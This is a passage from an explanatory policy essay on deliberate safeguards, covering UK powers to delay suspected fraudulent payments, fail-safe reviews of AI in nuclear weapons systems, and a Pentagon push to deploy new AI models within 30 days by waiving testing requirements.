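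One good reason to stop a payment before it leaves is that receiving firms returned only 16% of the value of victims' claims once the money had gone. But firms worried about holding up wages, supplies and house purchases, although the financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays. Criminals may also have moved to payments that the new rules don't cover. Losses from international transfer scams were £39 million higher in 2025 than in 2023, and banks can use the new power only for sterling payments within the UK.

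AI makes it more practical to delay only some payments. One bank told Frontier Economics that it uses 33 AI-driven models to pick out payments for staff to discuss with customers. Before 2008 every transfer waited because the system was slow. Now most payments can go through at once, while a few wait for that conversation.

### Independent reviews of nuclear systems

Fail-safe reviews are another designed safeguard for nuclear forces. An independent panel examines nuclear weapons and the systems around them for ways that someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. The panel can find where a limit is missing or has stopped working, but the review doesn't impose limits itself. The United States completed one in 1992, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

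In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear risks, published Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. Williams calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems largely behaved as designed, that human judgment was central, and that tests could establish whether a technology worked. She argues that AI may undermine all of these assumptions. Developers of advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

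Williams also points out that AI is entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support as well as command and control. A panel that examined only the launch controls could miss AI elsewhere, just as it would have missed the fault behind the false alarms of 1980.

A panel could check whether officers still have sensor data that no AI has filtered, and weigh that safeguard against the risk that they will reject a true warning. But if the review takes a year and the military updates its model every three months, the version reviewed will be four updates old when the panel reports. The panel could instead set tests that every new version must pass, but someone would have to run them each time, and commanders would have to wait for the results. Much of the work would also be secret, so the public could not easily tell whether anyone had acted on it.

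### Thirty days to deploy a model

The U.S. military is trying to shorten that wait. In an AI strategy memo issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the latest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, certification and security approval. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days, a rule that could also weaken the isolation between systems.

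Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system may not do what its users intend. He sees military AI as a race that the force that learns and updates faster will win, and he considers models that are months or years old unacceptable. Delay does make systems less secure. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), a single security authorization can take 12 to 18 months, while the leading models change every few months. By the time a version is approved, it may have weaknesses that a newer one has fixed.

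However, Hegseth applied this judgment to the whole department without estimating either risk. A rough comparison shows why the answer should vary:

A test is worth its delay if: chance it catches a serious fault × cost of that fault > days of delay × daily benefit of the new model

Suppose a new model would save $100,000 a day and testing it takes 60 days, so the delay costs $6 million. If the test has a 5% chance of catching a serious fault, it pays for itself only if the fault would cost more than $120 million. A program that drafts routine letters is very unlikely to make a mistake that expensive, but one that chooses targets or interprets missile warnings easily could.

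Jordan Kane, an AI policy fellow, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, agree with Hegseth that removing barriers at the Pentagon was long overdue. But they object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. Hegseth cut the staff of the independent test office by about half in May 2025. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) describe that office as the Pentagon's safety net. Both are former directors of the office, so they know its work but may be inclined to defend it.

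Kane and Chaudhry's most worrying example is Maven, a system that helps identify targets. In a 2024 evaluation, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, commanders used a language model through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry acknowledge that the system may have improved a great deal since 2024, but no independent test has shown whether it has.

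They would keep two checks separate. Security approval determines whether software could endanger the network it runs on, and they would speed it up with provisional approvals and continuous monitoring. Capability evaluation tests whether the software does what its supplier claims and how it fails, and they would not let anyone waive it. This seems to be the best available proposal, because it addresses much of the delay Hegseth objects to and keeps the test most likely to catch a wrong target. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly argues that the military should accept more risk but that testing and oversight should be "modernized, not eliminated".

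Kane and Chaudhry do not show that the 30-day target has caused a failure. The department has also moved more slowly than its strategy demands, missing its July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects. But the safeguards are late too. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an AI oversight subcommittee, but by August all three deadlines had passed and the department had set up none of them.

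The public memo doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The board can't waive the 2025 law on AI and nuclear safeguards, because it is a statute. Some of the military's rules for certifying nuclear systems may be easier to set aside if they exist only as department policy.

### Limits that someone has to pay for

A deliberate limit shows up in a budget or timetable every year, but the harm it prevents usually isn't recorded anywhere. When a slow machine provided protection by accident, no one could save money by cutting that protection. A manager who cuts a deliberate safeguard such as testing saves money immediately, and any resulting failure may come years later, under a different manager.

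Suppose a limit costs $1 million a year and prevents a $50 million loss that would otherwise have a 5% chance of happening each year. The limit is worth keeping because it prevents an average of $2.5 million a year in losses. But if a manager removes it and leaves after three years, there is an 86% chance that no loss will have happened by then and the removal will look like a $3 million saving.

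People inconvenienced by a limit have reasons to ask for exceptions. During the FCA's consultation, some respondents wanted to exempt payments that customers start through another company's app, because a merchant might not release goods while a payment was on hold. The FCA replied that its guidance could not exempt them. The request was reasonable, but several such exceptions could give fraudsters an easy way around the delay.

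Evidence makes a limit easier to defend. The five-second trading pause in 2010 had an obvious benefit because prices began to recover as soon as it ended. Most limits never succeed so publicly, so the people who run them need to keep records. If banks published how many frauds they had stopped and how many honest customers they had delayed, a later minister could judge whether the 72-hour power to hold payments was worth keeping, and banks could see whether they were holding too many.

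Making a limit hard to remove also helps. An operator can change a pump's software limit in seconds, but replacing its impeller takes a mechanic and a shutdown. Similarly, the Barrier Removal Board can waive a department rule at a monthly meeting, while changing a statute takes an act of Congress. But a limit that is hard to remove may outlast its purpose. If the town installs a stronger water main, the small impeller may do nothing except weaken the showers in houses on the hill. The engineer who fits the impeller should attach a label to the pump giving the reason for the limit and the pressure the main can withstand.
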